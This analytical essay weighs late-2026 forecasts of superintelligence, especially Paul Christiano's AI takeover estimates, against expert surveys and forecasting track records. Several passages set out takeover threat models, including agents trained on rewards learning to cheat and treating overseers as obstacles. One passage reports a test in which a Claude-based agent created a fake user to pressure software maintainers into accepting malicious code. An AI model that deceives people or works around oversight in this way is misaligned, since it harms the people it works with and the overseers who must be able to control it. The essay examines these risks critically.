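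Models could already hack when the scientists signed the letter, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could sign as readily as someone who expects it in 2028. The letter is good evidence that many scientists find current safeguards inadequate, but it doesn't show that all 400 signers expect superintelligence soon.

### What Christiano forecast

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and he runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longtime believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI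 Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

From 9 to 11 November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that Hinton co-founded. He began with the claim he considered most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. Christiano (2026) explained in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that by a takeover he means AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless, he said, as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after such a takeover.

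"High risk" doesn't mean that he expects a takeover. The table lists separately the estimates he gave that autumn. The first comes from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) and the second from BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The last two come from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

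| When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| October | AI that people would struggle to defeat if it turned on them | 6 to 18 months | "a real chance" |
| Lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | "high risk" |
| Lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | 6 to 12 months | "meaningful risk" |
| Lecture, 9 November | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | None given | "something like a coin flip" |
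| Patel interview, November | Loss of control | 1 year | More like 10% than 1% |
| Patel interview, November | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | 1 year | About one in three |

If he still stands by 15%, he puts the chance of no takeover by autumn 2029 at 85%, so reaching that date without a takeover wouldn't show that he was wrong. He told the Toronto audience that he has no quantitative model for the risk and that any number is a subjective opinion. He also expects much of the risk to come after the next 12 months.

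His language became more alarming between September and November, but his estimate of the risk may have changed very little. The earlier figure of 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% in relative terms, since it is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. In the second lecture he did say that he now put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about two in three, up from even odds two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data (Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026)). If all the risk depended on acceleration, this change would raise 4% to just over 5%.

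Christiano made the larger revision over three years. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure surrounding the sun to capture its energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. That is an extreme standard even for superintelligence, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with his 2026 ones. Still, going from 15% in about seven years to one in three in a single year is a very large change. He told Patel in November that the most obvious way his predictions had been wrong was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated", and that this was already true a year before.

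### From faster research to loss of control

In Toronto, Christiano supported his argument with a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made up of real freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI had completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November. He also said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the whole previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning, the field that produces AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but added that companies are investing far more in automating it.

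The comparison is fair for research skill but weaker for speed, because more ideas help only if there are enough chips to test them. A proof checker can judge a mathematical argument with little computing, whereas a new way of training AI has to be tried out, which may occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks.

Next, Christiano expects AI to take over AI research completely. OpenAI had said this might be possible within 18 months. Christiano called his own forecast extremely uncertain and wrote that it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Once it happens, each improvement in AI also improves the AI systems that work on the next one. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than there has been since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. He believes the result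 would be superintelligence.

This is the weakest step, because it depends on two quantities that nobody has measured under those conditions. Suppose that AI's research ability doubles in six months. The next doubling needs k times as much research, because the easier ideas are gone, but the improved AI does research s times as fast. It therefore takes

6 × k/s months

and every later doubling changes by the same factor, if k and s stay constant. With k = 1.5 and s = 2, the next two doublings take about 4.5 and 3.4 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If a shortage of chips holds s to 1.3, they take about 6.9 and 8 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest difference in the effect of chips decides between an explosion and a fizzle.

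Christiano acknowledges that the evidence here is very uncertain. He gives weight to METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, because that figure already accounts for diminishing returns and the shortage of chips. It is the best evidence available, although METR's researchers could not publish the private data behind it. But people still direct the research at these companies. OpenAI reported in September that humans had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work its researchers handed over (Fortune (2026)). A doubling under those conditions doesn't show what will happen when AI researchers far outnumber the chips they need. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this one of the biggest gaps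 in his forecast and thinks self-improvement could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". METR (2026) had warned in January about a similar problem with the AI Futures Project's model, whose dates depend heavily on how sharply growth in time horizons will accelerate.

The last step in Christiano's argument is from superintelligence to loss of control. Like Bengio, he thinks that rewarding agents for high scores can teach them to cheat, and he adds that such an agent may then treat the people who would stop it as an obstacle. He gave an example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Field (2026) describes in *‘Sock puppets’*. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude created a fake user to pressure the human maintainers of a software project to accept malicious code. Christiano told reporters in October that such incidents had caused only "very small-scale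 harms" so far, but that much more powerful systems could do irreversible damage.

Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but suspects that many people reject the claim that a single incident could grow until nobody can reverse it. He lists several ways it might end well, such as an AI securing its reward and losing interest in further control, or people noticing in time. He also says that Christiano could have described much the same danger in 2016, apart from the dates. The main new element is therefore the timing, which depends on the weakest step.

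Christiano's figures are fairly consistent. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, multiplied by a 50% chance that it takes over, gives about 17%. He told Patel that the risk over the next year would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Someone who agreed with him about alignment but put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in 30 would get less than 2% by the same multiplication.

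### Ten years or eighteen months

Hinton introduced Christiano in Toronto and told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. On 11 November he described the lectures' effect on him. He had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, "and so I'm the one who's sort of been scaring other people", but Christiano was saying that it might happen in the next 18 months. "And that's terrifying", Hinton said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). He said he would pass this on to government leaders that Friday.

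In his remarks, Hinton reported Christiano's estimate and his own fear of it, saying "might" both times. He did not say that he now expected superintelligence within 18 months, although a widely shared Twitter post claimed that Christiano had convinced him. His remarks don't contradict his old estimate, since there can be a small chance of superintelligence within 18 months and a good chance within ten years.

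To the extent that Hinton changed his forecast, deference to Christiano explains the change better than new evidence does. Hinton named no result, test or model that had changed his mind since his Vienna lecture earlier that autumn, in which he called ten years a good estimate. He had deferred to colleagues before, when he lowered his estimate of the risk of AI taking control because colleagues he respects thought it much smaller. Such deference can be sensible, since Christiano had spent two years on AI safety for the US government and follows the evidence on automated research more closely than Hinton, who left Google in 2023. Hinton's alarm is then better understood as an endorsement of Christiano's judgment.

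This matters to anyone who counts how many experts agree. If Hinton repeats Christiano's 18 months, two famous people give the figure but only one of them has estimated it. Statisticians have a formula for the value of overlapping opinions. If n experts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always err together), averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

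n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent experts.

The warnings given that autumn are probably highly correlated, though nobody has measured this. Christiano's September statement cites Pachocki's essay and OpenAI's forecast that AI might be able to automate research within 18 months. In November he relied on METR's work at Anthropic, Amodei's company. He and Amodei had also co-written an influential paper on AI safety in 2016. The people who gave warnings have seen many of the same results in mathematics and programming. If those results lead one of them to misjudge how fast AI research will speed up, the others will probably make the same mistake.

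### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

Hinton addressed the leaders of the 27 EU countries in Dublin on 13 November, at their first summit on AI. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had given the opening session to Hinton, who was to speak about society, security and international governance, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, who was to speak about European sovereignty and competitiveness. Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI, according to Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*.

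The leaders discussed regulation, global governance and how to build up Europe's AI industry while developing the technology responsibly (Burne and Euronews, *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks*, 2026). Freedom Bunker writes that they had come mostly to talk about catching up with the United States and China. The EU had promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, but a dispute over its next long-term budget had stalled seven of those centres. A row over who should speak for Europe in the Ukraine peace talks also took up some of the leaders' time.

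Costa had announced "a first dedicated discussion", and EU leaders' meetings outside Brussels are normally informal and don't adopt binding decisions. So Hinton gave his figure of 18 months to people who could act on it, but at a meeting for exchanging views. The other guest, Mensch, spoke about how Europe could compete with the leading companies, none of which is European. A leader who believed Hinton's warning would instead want those companies to slow down.

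### Too early, overdue or overdone

Some critics, including LeCun, reject short dates altogether. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of this kind, Kokotajlo and others imagined a runaway acceleration of AI research within a few years. Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* in May 2025, and complained that its central premises were simply asserted. Christiano has far more data than anyone had then, but they mostly support the first part of his argument. The strength of the feedback from automated research is still largely an assumption.

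At least one sceptic has changed their mind. A 2025 post titled *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised people who extended METR's trend to predict very capable AI before 2030. Its author later added, "It looks like I was wrong!"

Others fall between these positions, expecting very powerful AI fairly soon but not within months. Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. Patel, who interviewed Christiano for the podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

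Mowshowitz thought people should have made the November revisions earlier, but he also found some of them overdone. He considered shorter timelines correct but worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027. He put the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought it realistic but unlikely that humanity would lose control of its future that year. He advised against plans that assume more time than this, and against plans that fail if the crucial events take longer.

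If he is right that people were catching up with old evidence, the alarm in November is weaker evidence of new developments that month than it seems. Dozens of people who revise their forecasts in the same week may all be reacting to METR's report, which confirmed what they could have known in the summer.

### Who gains from a warning

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. The Associated Press notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings from AI executives as hype, and there is a financial reason for the suspicion. Investors were putting a lot of money into self-improving AI when Pachocki's essay appeared. One start-up in the field, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised $650 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. A statement by OpenAI's chief scientist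 that self-improvement may be close sounds like good news to such investors. Urgency also helps some safety organisations raise money. Infobae reports that the technology site Gizmodo raised this point about Christiano's warning but thought it cynical to consider only that motive.

The usual answer is that many of these people are asking for a slowdown, which would reduce their companies' sales and perhaps their lead. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This answer is only partly convincing, because most of them want their competitors to slow down too. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signers of a July letter from staff at the companies did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the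 option of slowing down later with outside support. Asking for such an option requires little of the companies. An agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers, since Amodei's plan would relax the competition law that normally prevents them from coordinating.

Warnings from researchers who have quit AI companies are harder to dismiss as marketing. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton gave up his job on a safety team at Anthropic the same week to "hold AI companies accountable". Their resignations are good evidence that they believe their warnings, though they could still be wrong about the timing.

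The commercial objection matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as the internal results that lead Pachocki to expect self-improvement. It matters much less for the autumn's mathematical proofs, which anyone can verify with a checking program.

Christiano is a special case because he sits on a board that oversees OpenAI. He wrote under his September statement that he owns no OpenAI shares, and he gave the Toronto lectures in a personal capacity. Several readers of the statement feared the opposite bias, that a board member would play down the danger. He confirmed that he had once signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff, which included a promise not to disparage the company. If those readers are right, his published estimates are milder than the ones he would give if he were not on the board.

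## Whether the prominent voices are typical, and how well researchers have forecast AI

Journalists picked most of the people who spoke out about AI between 2023 and 2026, usually because they were famous or had something startling to say. Surveys also include researchers whom nobody interviews. On the whole, these researchers expected powerful AI later than Hinton or Christiano did, but in 2023 they too began to expect it sooner than they had before.

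### The field's own change of mind

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest of these surveys in October 2023 and described it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. In one question, the group asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to consider only whether this would be feasible, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

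The 1,714 people who answered that question each gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that such machines will be possible by year t, and N is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year when F reaches 50%. Few respondents may hold that view themselves, since some expected such machines within a few years and others in hundreds of years.

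The estimated date was 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, and 2060 in the 2022 survey. By the 2023 survey, 14 months later, it had moved 13 years closer, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered more venues than the earlier ones, but researchers from the two original venues gave much the same answers as the rest.

Hinton, Hofstadter and Bengio were typical in revising their expectations in 2022 or 2023. The survey is better evidence of a real surprise than their interviews, because Grace and colleagues didn't choose respondents for having changed their minds. However, few respondents can have been veterans, since half had worked in their area of AI for five years or less.

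The change also looks smaller for individual tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. If researchers had learned something definite about what AI could do, the nearer dates should have moved more, so part of the 13-year shift was probably a change of mood.

Hinton's range in May 2023 ran from 2028 to 2043, a little earlier than the survey's date. He was talking about intelligence, while the survey's milestone also covers physical work and cost, so he may have been close to the middle of his field. Bengio was much less typical. He put 90% on the same range, when the survey's combined curve was still below 50% in 2043. (He took part in the survey himself and is among the respondents who agreed to be named.)

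The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is therefore above the median but not unusual. Christiano is further from the field in thinking that superintelligence could follow within months once AI does all AI research. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after it could do every task. That figure had not changed since 2016, although the forecast of when AI could do every task had.

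### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked 774 other respondents a nearly identical question: when could machines carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people? Their answers gave a date of 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. They suggest that respondents may have become more cautious after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, or may have pictured companies actually adopting the machines. A gap of more than 60 years also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

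The question's format also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the year in which they expected the chance to reach 50%, and they put it 17 years away. The others gave the chance for certain fixed years, and their answers imply a date 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision between 2022 and 2023 that made the survey famous. The revision still holds, because AI Impacts weights the two formats equally every time, and even the 2023 group with the later forecast expected an earlier date than the combined result of 2022.

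Some answers contradict each other. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the survey's chance of AI that can do every task at 25% by the early 2030s, but the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%. The first milestone includes the second, so it should not be more likely. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents chose computing and mathematics more often than any other category. Three years later, AI had advanced furthest in those two fields.

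A survey that gives 2047 or 2116 depending on how the question is worded can't establish when human-level AI will arrive. It can still show which way opinion is moving if the questions stay the same from one survey to the next.

### Who answers and who doesn't

About 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not answer. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results overstate how common that worry is. For example, if they were twice as likely to reply as the rest, a figure of 38% among respondents would mean 23% of the whole group was worried. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they found the subject distressing, the figure for the whole group would be 55%.

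Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in the invitations and offered everyone $50, to draw in people with no strong feelings about the subject. They looked for a large bias and found no sign of one. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the others did. If the sample overrepresented this group by 20 percentage points, an average forecast would be about two years too early.

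Earlier surveys had a bigger problem with who answered them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds of human-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, based on a survey run in 2012 and 2013. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, examined its respondents in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group was the most eager to take part. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. People who attend such a conference presumably think general intelligence can be built fairly soon.

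In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, sent a question about superintelligence to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society that elects fellows for distinguished work. Eighty replied, including Hinton and Brooks. More than nine in ten thought superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never come. These eminent researchers were more sceptical than the enthusiasts, and the few who have since become famous for their alarm came from this sceptical group.

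The heads of AI companies are also a self-selected group, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to found a company to build it. According to Wladawsky-Berger, these company heads predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

### Scaling, and a date of 2050

The AAAI published another survey in March 2025, as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents therefore agreed with LeCun and Sutton.

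However, the question gives no date, and doubting one method doesn't necessarily mean expecting a long wait. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. When the AAAI collected its answers, companies had only just begun to sell models trained at length to reason, so respondents could disagree about whether that training counted as scaling or as a new idea.

The newest large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of more than 330 chosen experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, set up the panel in 2025 to collect forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the plan. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists among the 277 respondents in the second round. The others were economists, people from industry, and researchers at policy institutes, who were the largest group.

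In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked this panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median date if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

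The panel's date is no earlier than the AI Impacts date, even though its definition is easier to meet and AI had improved for another two and a half years. This doesn't show that expectations shifted later, because the respondents are different people. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) who had also answered in 2025, expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 had risen slightly. Hinton's ten-year forecast and the AI companies' dates are much earlier than the panel's.

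The same survey gives a reason to doubt the panel. In April 2026 the best 80% time horizon was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert also expected eight hours by 2030, which implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years after 2026, although the horizon had been doubling every seven months or faster. If it kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours early in 2027.

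One widely repeated result from the panel was also misleading. In *Introducing LEAP*, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding cures for cancer. A reader objected that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose this scenario as the closest to reality, not how likely it was. Someone who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose it, and that most will choose another, would answer 23% but think the chance of rapid progress is close to zero.

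### Early predictions that came too soon

A typical view may still be wrong, and AI researchers have made famous mistakes. In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell the next year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 30 years late. The theorem prediction arguably didn't come true until 2026. In a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

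Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later disputed the quotation.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, was more careful. In his 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine", he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but an event with, say, a 55% chance of happening still fails to happen 45% of the time, so his miss is weaker evidence of poor judgment than Simon's misses are.

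These men weren't typical either. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level intelligence would take at least 50 years, and they were right that it wouldn't arrive before 2022.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in their 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. People may favor dates about twenty years away because they are near enough to be interesting but far enough away that few people will check them later.

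Hinton's and Bengio's estimate of "five to 20 years" partly fits that habit, which is a reason for caution. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit it. The forecast date was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the wait shrank by more than the time that had passed between surveys.

### When forecasters were too slow

Hinton's radiology forecast and the promises of driverless cars that Brooks has scored were too optimistic, as early AI forecasts were. But since about 2021, forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have mostly underestimated it.

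In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict AI's best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model reached 50%. Steinhardt repeated the contest for 2023 and described it in *AI forecasting two years in*. The forecasters underestimated the scores again. By then, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had corrected much of their bias, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

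A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and spent four months trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

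| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' estimates about one in 500. Those odds exaggerate the forecasters' failure, because a general improvement in language models lay behind all four results. The forecasters made one big mistake about that improvement, not four separate ones. The lowest estimate in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, is a fairer measure of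 how surprised they should have been.

Both groups expected far too much from green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the existing trend. This favours measures like METR's, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which such a formula can predict easily.

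People who forecast the first 38 questions well were no more or less worried about the long-term danger of AI than those who forecast them badly. Someone can therefore be right about the pace of AI without having special authority on whether it will end in disaster.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a group that had signed up to predict AI progress for 2025 was about right on several benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Its members tended to expect human-level AI early, so they don't represent the whole field.

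Forecasters again underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would at least substantially help to solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of the doubters wrote that the current kind of AI could not produce the deep new concepts required. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required AI to work independently. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

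Some of the forecasts were low because of prize rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several of LEAP's experts took this to rule out the early dates. Also, an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single occurrence doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong. But the 27-year estimate didn't depend on prize rules, and it was about 24 years too long.

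### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project publishes its estimates with numbers and reasons every few months, so its revisions are unusually easy to follow.

| Published | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that codes better than the best people | 2027 to 2028 (the group's model) |
| December 2025 | AI that can replace all of a company's programmers | 2032 (model); late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
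| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 (all the authors) |

The last two rows describe a harder milestone than the ones before, so the estimates shortened by more than the dates suggest.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes most of the December 2025 delay to a better calculation of how much AI speeds up AI research before it has automated all programming, rather than to events. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that a "doom timeline" had been delayed, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in his scenario. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a median of mid-2032 for automated coding at the time, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and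 a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. The change in the median was small compared with that 58-year range.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened the estimate again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). New models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his figure for the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by just over six months, which is a good part of the revision.

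In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and cite METR's report as the biggest single reason.

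It would be easy to conclude that the group doesn't know what it is doing, but revisions in both directions are what a sensible forecaster should make. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance and expects news next month. The news has a one-in-five chance of being good evidence for the event, which would raise the estimate to 60%, and otherwise it will lower the estimate to 10%. The average of the possible later estimates is then

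0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

and so equals the present one. If it came out higher, the forecaster would already know which way the next revision was likely to go and should make it today. The April update carries the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and so far the group has kept that promise. Its growing confidence in August is harder to defend, since its forecast was about to fail badly.

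Other people's forecasts changed direction at the same times. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress that year had seemed plausible and hadn't come. In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year because AI's performance was so uneven (HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026)). By November, timelines were generally getting shorter.

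### What a statement of surprise is worth

An unbiased forecaster should be surprised in both directions. If progress is equally likely to turn out above or below someone's expectation, the chance that it turns out above five times in a row is one in 32. A researcher who says every year that AI has moved faster than expected has therefore probably been expecting too little, and listeners should raise that person's current forecast, but not by much. The surprises may all have one cause, as in the 2022 tournament, and interviewees tend to remember the times they were amazed better than the times when little happened.

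People who expected roughly what has happened make less interesting interview guests, because they cannot say that the speed of AI has surprised them. Around 2000, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s from the growth of computing power. The AI Futures Project thinks that such forecasts have held up well. They look a little better in hindsight than they should, since there were many forecasts at the time and people now remember the ones that look good. Hans Moravec, who pioneered the same method, first predicted AGI for 2010.

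A hypothetical example shows why the choice of guests matters. If 5% of 2,000 senior researchers are badly surprised in an ordinary year and 30% in a year when AI leaps ahead, there are 100 surprised researchers in the first case and 600 in the second. Producers looking for five surprised guests could find them in either year, so viewers would learn almost nothing about which kind of year it had been. A random sample of 20 researchers would be far more informative, because it would include about one surprised researcher in the ordinary year and six in the other. For this reason, the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts survey is stronger evidence than a dozen interviews from 2023.

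Another problem is that many of the warnings of November 2026 relied on the same source, METR's report about Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication because it could have helped competitors. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the report has a 30% chance of being seriously wrong, a forecast that depends on it has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, however many people make that forecast.

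The people concerned also know each other well, though this doesn't make the report wrong. Mother Jones describes a small world of non-profits in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is another of the alarmed voices. METR takes no money from AI companies but has acknowledged strong social ties between its staff and theirs.

In November, OpenAI published more detailed data on its own research than Anthropic had allowed METR to show. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress. The two companies may really differ, or one of the estimates may be off. But OpenAI's result is a better test of the claim of a doubling than the opinions of ten more forecasters who have read about it, because it rests on separate evidence.

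Knuth's surprise in February 2026 was independent in this sense, because it did not depend on METR or on anyone's timeline. But a single solved problem is weak evidence of when AI will take over research.

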